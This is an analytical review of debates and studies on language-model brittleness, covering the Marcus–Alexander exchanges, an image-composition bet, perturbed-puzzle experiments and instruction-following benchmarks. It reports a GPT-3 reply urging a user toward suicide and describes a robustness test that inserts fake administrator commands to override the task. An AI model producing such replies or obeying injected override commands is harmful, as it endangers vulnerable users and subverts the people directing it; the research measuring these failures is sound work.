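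The blogger Scott Alexander retried the prompts in June 2022 on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet* (2022). By his count, the model got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, and 4.5 of six that he took from the GPT-3 list. He gave half a point for the lawyer prompt because, in the model's answer, the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but now considered apologising to the court.

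Alexander also thought some of the failures came from the wording of the prompts. One prompt had someone leave their keys in a pub, go home, and then say "My keys are now". The newer model put the keys in a purse, which is wrong for a logic puzzle but plausible in a story. When Alexander asked directly where the keys were, the model said they were in the bar. This partly excuses the model, though critics also complain about sensitivity to wording. A reader commenting on a later post by Alexander reported that models now handle a further group of Marcus's GPT-2 examples perfectly well.

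Marcus told Hoffmann about absurd solutions to river-crossing puzzles, in which someone has to ferry people or goods across a river in a small boat. He gave no exact wording, model or date, so we can't follow this example in the same way. A later success or failure on some other river puzzle would be little evidence about this one, and systematic experiments with altered puzzles are better evidence.

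### The argument between Alexander and Marcus

Alexander saw a cycle in this history. Somebody releases a model, and a critic (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks it can't do and says they need real intelligence. Then a bigger model of the same kind does them, and the critics find slightly less trivial tasks. He didn't claim that this proved Marcus wrong, since a chatbot could overcome every listed fault and still have nothing like human intelligence. But if a larger model of the same kind can do a task, the smaller model's failure was poor evidence that the approach lacked something essential.

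Marcus replied a day later, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He accepted that any given question was now more likely to get a correct answer, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He and Davis had sorted GPT-3's failures into kinds, including physical, social and biological reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he said newer models still failed in all of these ways. He cared whether people could reproduce the general phenomenon, not whether one string of words still produced an error.

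He also criticised the retest. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it now included the published examples. Alexander had also retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the new one did worse on others. When Davis ran the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a more modest improvement, with fewer wacky answers but also some backsliding.

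The point about selection is strong. Suppose a model gets each question on a list right 60% of the time, at random. If we ask it the missed questions again, it will get about 60% of them right without having improved. Alexander's 4.5 out of six is therefore weak evidence of progress. He had a better answer to the point about training data, at least for the GPT-2 prompts. He tried a similar example alongside each one and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

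In a second essay, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander asked why improvement should stop short of human level. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the brain at 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. On these numbers, a network 100,000 times smaller than a brain reasoned poorly and one 1,000 times smaller reasoned noticeably better, which gives little reason to think a brain-sized one must fail. He then imagined a test containing every reasoning problem, on which GPT-2 scored 20% and GPT-3 40%. Since Marcus agreed that each version beat the last and couldn't name a kind of problem that no later version would solve, Alexander asked why some later version shouldn't score 100%.

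Alexander added that people fail odd questions too. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He also cited the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and did not talk of what he had not seen. Alexander suggested that people have no separate faculty for modelling the world, and that brains learn shallow patterns first and deeper ones later, until some of the deep ones amount to logic. He was close to 50% confident in this.

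The child presumably had some model of the world and still missed about a quarter of the questions, so GPT-3's score of 63% can't show that it had none. But this gives little reason to trust GPT-3, because nobody would give a five-year-old control of a company's database. The peasant's answer seems to merit a different reading from Alexander's. He declined to assert something he had no experience of, which is closer to saying "I don't know" than to GPT-2's confident inventions.

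In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus objected that he had never claimed proof. He regarded the failures of such large and expensive systems as "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives. He also didn't think human error was an excuse, because although people are bad at arithmetic, a machine doesn't become generally intelligent by making arithmetic errors. He pointed to BIG-bench, a 442-author study of language models, which found that larger models improved on many tasks but not on all, and concluded that some would need new approaches as well as scale.

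Alexander's extrapolation was a reasonable forecast of average scores, and it did well on these prompts. But we can't infer from a rise from 20% to 40% where the curve will flatten, and a model that scores 99% may still fail in unexpected places. Marcus is right that a corrected example doesn't show that the underlying fault has gone. But his position needs to allow for some result that would count against it, and no retest could do so if every success is treated as a patch and every failure as evidence of the fault.

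New questions of the same kind and difficulty would be a fairer test. In 2023, Jessica Taylor, who collects AI forecasts, made a prediction about a prompt asking for 20 words containing particular repetitions. She thought models might solve that exact prompt by 2025 but would probably still fail a similar one that people find easy, which is roughly what Marcus's argument implies. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she judged her forecast false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. This evidence is limited because it covers only one puzzle and she judged the result herself.

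### The bet on compositional pictures

The exchange had begun over errors made by OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which would include the right objects but combine them wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of these errors. A commenter called Vitor replied that they showed the lack of an internal world model, and the two bet $100.

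They agreed on five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail;
- the astronaut and the fox;
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, in pixel art.

A model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, and it would pass a prompt if at least one picture was right in every detail. Alexander would win if any model passed three of the five by June 2025.

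Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three. Professional raters at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, gave it only one, and Alexander agreed to wait. The raters also scored the January 2024 attempt below; the other scores are Alexander's. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that Gwern, the writer both sides had accepted as judge, agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won.

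| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best then available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

The scores depend somewhat on who marks them. Alexander gave Imagen 3 a score of three, whereas *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, gave it four. The rule of ten attempts is also generous, since a model that gets a picture right only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.8^10). DALL-E 3's total score doesn't show how much its results varied between prompts. Nine of its ten cat pictures were right, according to Edwin Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, but it never put the bell on the llama's tail. GPT-4o produced its successful pictures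 on the first try, which is much more convincing than the minimum the bet required.

Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), accepting the result of the bet but rejecting Alexander's description of it as a bet that AI would "master" image composition. He asked the same model for five figures on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He suspected that the old prompts, public for three years, were in the training data, perhaps with extra examples made to resemble them.

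Contamination is possible, but his comparison can't establish it because his new prompt was also harder, with an unusual detail for each of five figures. He also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That scene is about as complex as the ones in the bet, so this success suggests a skill that extends beyond the published prompts. But when Alexander tried a harder picture, of a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right either. So the model had improved a great deal at simple combinations but still failed as the details accumulated.

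Size alone may not have produced the improvement. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter (2022) pointed out that developers trained DALL-E to match captions with pictures, a task a network can do well while ignoring word order, whereas Imagen used a large language model trained on ordinary text. This difference supports Alexander's hunch that better language models would help, but it supports less strongly his bolder prediction of a system that was much bigger and "otherwise basically no different".

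By April 2026, a newer OpenAI model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, could draw a horse riding an astronaut, the scene in the title of one of Marcus's 2022 essays. In the picture that Willison (2026) posted, the astronaut was also riding a pelican on a bicycle, and the model had added a road sign nobody asked for that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". People choose which successes to post, just as critics choose which failures to post, so the picture shows that the model can draw such a scene but not how often it succeeds.

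### What a single failure establishes

A single failure proves that a particular model can fail on a particular prompt, which is enough to refute a claim of mastery and sometimes enough to decide how to use a system. Marcus cites an exchange published by Nabla in which someone asked GPT-3 whether they should kill themselves, and it replied that it thought they should. That exchange was enough to conclude, without an error rate, that GPT-3 shouldn't counsel patients unsupervised.

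To estimate a model's failure rate from a critic's examples, we need to know how many prompts the critic tried. Marcus and Davis tried roughly 150 on GPT-3. A model that failed 3% of them would still have produced four or five failures, enough for a damning article. To their credit, they published the full set, so readers could check. But they had designed the prompts to expose weaknesses, so even the full set doesn't measure how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use.

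Random variation also limits what a few repetitions can show. Language models usually choose among likely continuations partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. A model that got the picture right half the time would have about a 6% chance of producing Marcus's four failures in a row, while one that got it right a fifth of the time would have a 41% chance.

It is even harder to establish why a model failed, as when one broke an instruction not to lie. Marcus warns in his 2025 reply that many different mechanisms can produce the same output. He was cautioning about successes, but the point applies equally to failures. The record since 2020 also gives little reason to treat any one failure as permanent.

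### How the forecasts have fared

Marcus's claims about kinds of weakness have held up better than his specific examples. In 2022 he offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Marcus also said he would be very surprised if GPT-4 were reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that models of that generation had no range of easy questions that they answered without error, which supports his prediction.

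Marcus and Alexander's disagreement about the route to general intelligence remains unresolved. Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that it needs symbol manipulation. He accepted two of Alexander's forecasts as bets, but nobody can settle them until it is clear what general AI looks like. Alexander also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

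Marcus's longest-running challenge, from 2014, is for a system to watch a new film and explain why the characters act as they do or why a line is funny. In 2022 he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a larger GPT-3 with no other changes could do this for whole films and novels. Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2022) describes a bet Marcus offered Elon Musk that included the film task as one of five. The stake reached $500,000, but Musk had not replied when Marcus (2022) complained about it in Fortune. In the interview with Hoffmann, Marcus said models might manage the task some of the time but nowhere near as reliably as the average person. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but without an agreed pass rate it's hard to say what would meet the challenge.

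The film task then became the first of ten in a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. He pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins, so the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning. Several tasks, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases and 10,000 lines of code without bugs, test weaknesses that critics complain about. Others require Nobel-calibre discoveries or Pulitzer-calibre books. Brundage would still lose if AI did only the six tasks meant for ordinary adults and experts, so a win for Marcus wouldn't by itself show that models are brittle.

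Marcus is winning the bet so far. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor graded that as correct, adding that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero", though he is a party to the bet. Under its terms, the judges also consider what is technically feasible at modest cost, and a system might be able to do a task that nobody has yet tried with it.

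Optimists have also been badly wrong. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would win, but none did that year. Taylor found that the forecasts she collected about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but she notes that people who make bold near-term predictions tend to be enthusiasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked at a broader group over 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Both findings can be true, and a critic can be right about which weaknesses will last while others are right about how fast capability will grow.

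Marcus's next deadline is the end of 2027, when he predicts that clear failures of composition will still be easy to find. A related Manifold market, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?*, requires three questions that an average teenager could certainly answer and that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Traders put the chance at 43% in October 2025. Marcus would lose by that standard if the chatbot failed such questions one time in twenty, although few people would trust a chatbot with that failure rate to act alone on anything important.

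## Experiments that change a familiar puzzle

A single failure rarely shows why a model went wrong, so several research groups have run controlled experiments. They take a puzzle that models usually solve and change the names, the numbers, the wording or some irrelevant detail, but keep its logic the same. A model that has worked out the logic should do about equally well on every version. If accuracy drops, the researchers usually conclude that the model was matching the puzzle's surface features to something in its training data.

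Experiments that change a familiar puzzle bear directly on the first two steps of the critics' argument, that networks learn surface regularities and are brittle as a result. How much such an experiment shows depends on whether it changed anything besides the puzzle's surface.

### School arithmetic with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these problems into templates, with the names and numbers as variables, and generated 50 versions of each. They gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models, most of them small.

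In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. We can take it through the main kinds of change:

- New names: Oliver becomes Maria and the kiwis become plums. The answer is still 190.
- New numbers: with 31 on Friday and 40 on Saturday, the answer is 31 + 40 + 62 = 133.
- An irrelevant detail: five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190 again, because small kiwis are still kiwis.

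Given the version with the small kiwis, both Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, subtracted five and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. If the price drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces that to $18. These versions need more reasoning, so lower accuracy on them is weaker evidence of surface matching. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

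| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The effect of new names and numbers is smaller than the article's summary suggests. According to the summary, performance declines when only the numbers change, but GPT-4o's score barely changed, and two of the models in the table did slightly better. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. Harder arithmetic may also have contributed to the gap.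 Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. With four calculations per problem, that difference would account for about two of the eight points it lost.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise the variation in scores between the 50 sets of questions. For Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But if a model had an independent 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points by chance alone, and the reported standard deviation for Gemma2-9b-it is 3. Desi Ivanova and colleagues criticised the statistics in more detail, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under those critics' assumptions.

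They reply that someone who understands a problem doesn't answer it by tossing a weighted coin, and should get every version right. This is reasonable, because most of the models always chose their most likely continuation, so when an answer went from right to wrong, the change in the question was responsible. The variation therefore shows some brittleness, but not that the models were worse on average at unfamiliar versions.

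The irrelevant details had a much larger effect, which chance can't explain. The effect persisted even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the distracting detail. But some of the wording makes the mistake more likely. One question asks how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. A careful reader would ignore last year's prices, though they might wonder why the question includes an assumption about them. People normally expect the information in a question to be relevant, so it is reasonable for a model trained on human text to treat it as relevant too.

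### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle that leaves less room for such excuses. Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. In general, if Alice has *M* sisters, her brother has *M* + 1.

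They made four versions by changing only the numbers, all of them 7 or lower, and ran each version at least 30 times with each type of prompt. GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another almost never. The pattern held when they asked the model to think carefully or told it to output only a number. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy, at 59%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%. Most other models of that generation averaged below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

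Perhaps the models had trouble with family relationships, or with reading the numbers. To check, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have?
- How many siblings does Alice have?
- How many girls are there in total?

The last of these has the same answer as the original puzzle, *M* + 1. Models that had failed the original did well on all three, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. So the models could handle each part of the problem but didn't reliably combine the parts.

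The puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and solved nearly all the original versions, as well as a copy that replaced Alice with Bob. It then did badly on a similar unpublished puzzle with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Claude's training data included the published puzzle. They trained a small Llama model on examples of the original, and it showed the same pattern. Training on the published puzzle could therefore explain Claude's result, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

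Reasoning models did better, but unevenly. In a version about male and female friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. A smaller Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems, but 0.3% on the puzzle about friends. Two closed OpenAI models, o3-mini and o1-preview, averaged more than 70% over three newer puzzles, and their scores varied little between versions of a puzzle. Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that these two models had seen similar puzzles in training.

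This is better evidence of brittleness than the arithmetic problems, because the versions are equally hard and the control questions rule out several other explanations. A reader can't tell from the numbers which version GPT-4 will get wrong, so someone who tried one version and got a correct answer would have had little warning about the next, which may be why such failures surprise people. But all these puzzles test much the same relationship with only a handful of number pairs, a lack of diversity that Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore can't infer from the results how common such gaps are across the things people ask models to do.

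### Knowing a rule and applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) studied a related gap, between explaining a concept and using it. They say a model has "Potemkin understanding" when it defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it in a way that no person who understood the definition would. Their concern is partly about exams. A few good questions can test a person's understanding because people tend to misunderstand things in familiar ways that examiners know how to expose. If models go wrong in other ways, a high score on the same exam is much weaker evidence of understanding.

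A model that can say what "confidential" means may still put a confidential detail in an email, so its explanation doesn't prove that it will behave accordingly. But this mistake doesn't prove that the model failed to understand the word. A chess player can know every rule and still lose track of a piece, and o3's trouble with chess, which Marcus cited against it, may have been partly of this kind. An experimenter can separate ignorance of a rule from difficulty in following it by supplying the rule.

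Researchers at Apple did this with the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple recursive solution is to move everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the rest on top of it. Solving the puzzle with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

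Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models this puzzle and three others: swapping rows of checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying people across a river. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, and a program checked every move. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones.

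On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits.

Accumulating errors can't fully explain this. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that made a mistake on 2% of moves would make its first one after about 50 moves on average, but it would solve the 31-move puzzle only about 53% of the time (0.98^31). Claude almost always solved that puzzle, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger one. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, even though the same procedure solves both.

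Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They take this as evidence that the models have trouble both finding a solution and executing logical steps. For instruction-following, this is the most worrying result in the article, since someone who writes out a procedure expects the system to follow it.

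This result is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The prompt allowed the model to use the algorithm as a scratchpad but didn't require it to follow each step. The models had also probably seen the standard solution in training, so supplying it may have added nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues answered this second objection by repeating the test with the less familiar checkers puzzle, where the algorithm didn't help either. But the checkers algorithm is a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to do most of the searching itself.

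### The replies to Apple

Marcus took the results as support for his 1998 argument that networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He accepted that many people would also fail with eight disks, but said that we build computers to carry out long, tedious procedures without mistakes. The river puzzle gives his reading some support. Models made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four when ferrying three pairs of people, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rarer on the web, but they didn't measure how often either puzzle appeared in the training data.

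The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the tests mistook running out of space for a failure to reason, because models had to write out every move. If each move takes about ten tokens, thirteen disks would need about 82,000 tokens, well over the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from their revised version. Even twelve looks like too many, because the prompt told models to write the complete list of moves while thinking and again in the answer. But the list for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, so the output limit can't explain why models failed there.

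Some of the river puzzles were also impossible: under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The original scoring counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. This criticism was correct, and the revised version leaves those puzzles out. The models' failure with three pairs still counts, because that puzzle has a solution.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also recommends accepting solutions in other forms, to separate understanding an algorithm from executing it. A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and writing one is arguably better evidence of understanding than listing a thousand moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request for tools to a student's request to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

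Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. Letting the network run code defeats the purpose of testing whether it can carry out a long procedure unaided. But if a company wants to know whether it can trust an agent with that procedure, it would be odd to test the agent without the tools it will have at work. The replies leave intact a narrower claim than the title suggests: early 2025 reasoning models couldn't reliably carry out some simple procedures in their own text, even with ample space. This counts against a network working alone, but much less against a system that can hand the procedure to a program, as long as the model has understood which procedure the user wants.

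### Conflicting instructions and impossible premises

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at five levels. Six of the changes did not change the correct answer: paraphrase, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh made the problem unanswerable, so the correct response was to say so. Automatic checks, some by language models, rejected about a fifth of the altered problems and left 4,473 tests.

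Two of the four models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, scored within three percentage points of their results on the original problems under most of the changes (paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences and extra background). These scores give more weight to heavily altered questions. The other two were less robust. Irrelevant sentences reduced gpt-4o-mini's score from 89% to 68%, and typing errors reduced phi4-mini's from 72% to 47%.

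Some effects have clearly shrunk. Paraphrase and reformatting hardly affected the better models. Irrelevant information also seems to do less harm than it did in 2024, but part of that improvement may come from an easier test. The model gpt-4o-mini scored 68% with Golsefid's irrelevant sentences, but it had scored only 54% with those in GSM-Symbolic, which were written to look relevant.

All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions. The mildest were hints that suggested a wrong operation or a different approach, and the strongest were commands, supposedly from an administrator, to override the task. The two better models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy only at the strongest level, while gpt-4o-mini did so at the second. A model passes if it ignores the added instruction and solves the original problem. But both arrive in the same text, and it isn't obvious that a model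 should always obey the earlier one. As with the OpenAI model that posted its results in the wrong place, a failure may come from confusion about authority rather than about what the words mean.

How often the models flagged an unanswerable question depended on why it had no answer. They flagged 92% to 95% of questions that lacked essential information, but far fewer of those about things that nobody could yet know or that didn't exist. When the premise was impossible, the three larger models flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic. The small phi4-mini flagged it 47% of the time, so greater capability didn't help here.

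The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models to return a final number, but that can't be the whole explanation, since they usually declined to give one when information was missing. The scoring is also open to some doubt because the judge, gpt-4o-mini, was one of the models under test. Golsefid recommends checking a sample of the judge's decisions against human ones. The result still matters for step 4 of the critics' argument, because an agent that accepts an impossible request and produces a plausible result gives its user no warning that anything is wrong.

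Although Golsefid's study appeared in August 2026, its four models date from 2024 and 2025. The other experiments described here used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so we don't know from this work whether the leading models of 2026 still have these weaknesses. Most of the original questions are now public, so a newer model's good score on them would mean little unless it also did well on fresh versions.

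### Why accuracy drops

Surface matching is only one possible cause of a drop in score. A changed puzzle may need more steps or harder arithmetic, or its wording may suggest that an irrelevant fact matters. The model may also run out of space, or follow an instruction that the experimenter expected it to ignore. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The control questions in the Alice experiment are valuable because they rule out some of these causes, which a lower score alone cannot do.

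People make similar mistakes. French researchers once told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and many of the children answered by combining the numbers. They had learned that school problems have answers and that you find them by using the numbers provided, so their mistake doesn't show that they had no idea what an age is. Models may have picked up the same habit from the same kind of problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect the performance of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics to vary as much as the models' did, but they didn't test any schoolchildren.

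Even in a well-controlled experiment, a drop in accuracy is more direct evidence that a model uses an ability unreliably than that it lacks the ability. Nezhurina and colleagues found that when the better models solved the Alice puzzle, their written reasoning was usually correct too. They describe the ability as fragile and conclude that models can't use it robustly. This supports the critics' second step, brittleness, better than their first, because a model that had learned only surface patterns would have been unlikely to produce correct reasoning so often.

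## Tests of whether models follow instructions

Altered puzzles measure instruction-following only indirectly, because a model can interpret a request correctly and still get the answer wrong. Other researchers test it directly by giving a model a request with explicit requirements and checking whether the response meets them.

### Requirements a program can check

Human graders are slow and expensive, and a language model that grades another may be biased or miss errors. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids both kinds of grader by using only requirements that a short program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement. Under the strictest scoring, a response passes only if it meets every requirement in its prompt.

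Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 61.6% by that measure and GPT-5 scored 95.9%. They doubted that a score near 100% meant the models were reliable, because it comes from one wording of each request.

A pilot experiment used 48 prompts that set a length, varying the kind of limit ("at least", "at most" or "around") and the number of words (from 50 to 800 in steps of 10). A small change, such as from "at most 600" to "at most 610", could make the model Qwen3-8B fail on many of the prompts. Any answer of at most 600 words also meets the 610-word limit, so a model that can meet the first limit should also be able to meet the second.

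### Ten versions of each request

Dong and colleagues then built a larger test, IFEval++, by adding nine related prompts to each of the 541 originals. A language model wrote three of each kind. For a prompt that asks for a blog post about getting a good night's sleep, with at least 400 words, the changes look like this:

- Rephrasing: the prompt asks for a "blog-style article" on the best strategies, still with at least 400 words.
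- Harmless distractor: the prompt also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program ignores this addition and checks only the length.
- Changed requirement or task: the post should now have around 450 words. Where a requirement has no number to adjust, such as an answer in JSON (a standard data format), the task changes instead.

An automatic checker, whose prompt included the scoring program's code, removed faulty items. It caught 898 of 900 prompts that contained deliberate errors.

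The score is called reliable@*k*. For one item with *k* versions of the prompt,

reliable@*k* = 1 if the model passes all *k* versions, and 0 otherwise

and the benchmark reports the average over all items. Suppose a model passes all ten versions of one item and nine versions of another. It has passed 95% of the prompts, but its reliable@10 is 50%.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 scored highest, at 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3% from its IFEval score. The small model Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%. Because the original prompt is one of the ten, GPT-5's drop means that when it passes the original, there is about an 18% chance that it will fail at least one of the nine related prompts.

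GPT-5's score of 78.4% is better than we would expect if its failures were independent across prompts. A model with an independent 96% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten 66% of the time (0.96^10), so GPT-5's failures must cluster in certain items. The table gives the same comparison for other models, using each model's IFEval score as its chance of passing each prompt.

| Model | IFEval score | All ten, if failures were independent | All ten, observed |
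|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 44% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (late 2023) | 61.6% | 0.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

The related prompts are probably a little harder than the originals. If so, the independent figures should be even lower, and the clustering is stronger than it looks.

If a model always passed or always failed all ten versions of an item, the last column would equal the IFEval score. GPT-5 is a bit less than halfway between that and what independent failures would produce. Assuming it fails about 4% of all prompts, the items with any failure have about two failures each. The critics are therefore partly right that failures come as a surprise, since a model that fails one version of an item usually passes most of the others. But the failures also follow a pattern, because some kinds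 of requirement are much riskier than others. GPT-5 passed all ten versions of 97% of the items that asked for a title in a particular format, but only 44% of those that asked for an answer entirely in capital letters.

Rephrasing did the least harm. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrased versions for 90.4% of the items, compared with 88.7% for changed requirements or tasks and 86.5% for distractors. The gap was wider for Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 88.9% on rephrasing and about 80% on each of the other two. A rephrased prompt tests whether the model still recognises the same request, while the other changes also alter what it has to produce. If poor comprehension of wording were the main problem, we would expect rephrasing to do more harm than it did.

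Chance probably doesn't explain all of the failures. By default, Dong and colleagues had the models choose the most likely continuation instead of sampling at random. They also gave Llama-3.3-70B each original prompt ten times with random sampling, and it passed all ten for 85.6% of the items, compared with 71.0% on the related prompts.

### What improved the scores

Larger models and reasoning models were generally more reliable, but there were exceptions to both patterns. Qwen3-14B scored higher than Qwen3-32B, and the best open model, Llama-3.3-70B, isn't a reasoning model. Its predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B, is the same size but scored 14 points lower, at 57.1%. Something other than the number of parameters must explain the difference, and Dong and colleagues credit the training method. This counts against the claim that the kind of network determines brittleness, but it gives weaker support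 to the view that size alone will remove it.

Training on similar prompts also raised a small Qwen model's score from 34.8% to above 45%, while training on a general collection of instructions slightly lowered it. Adding a standing instruction to follow instructions well did not help.

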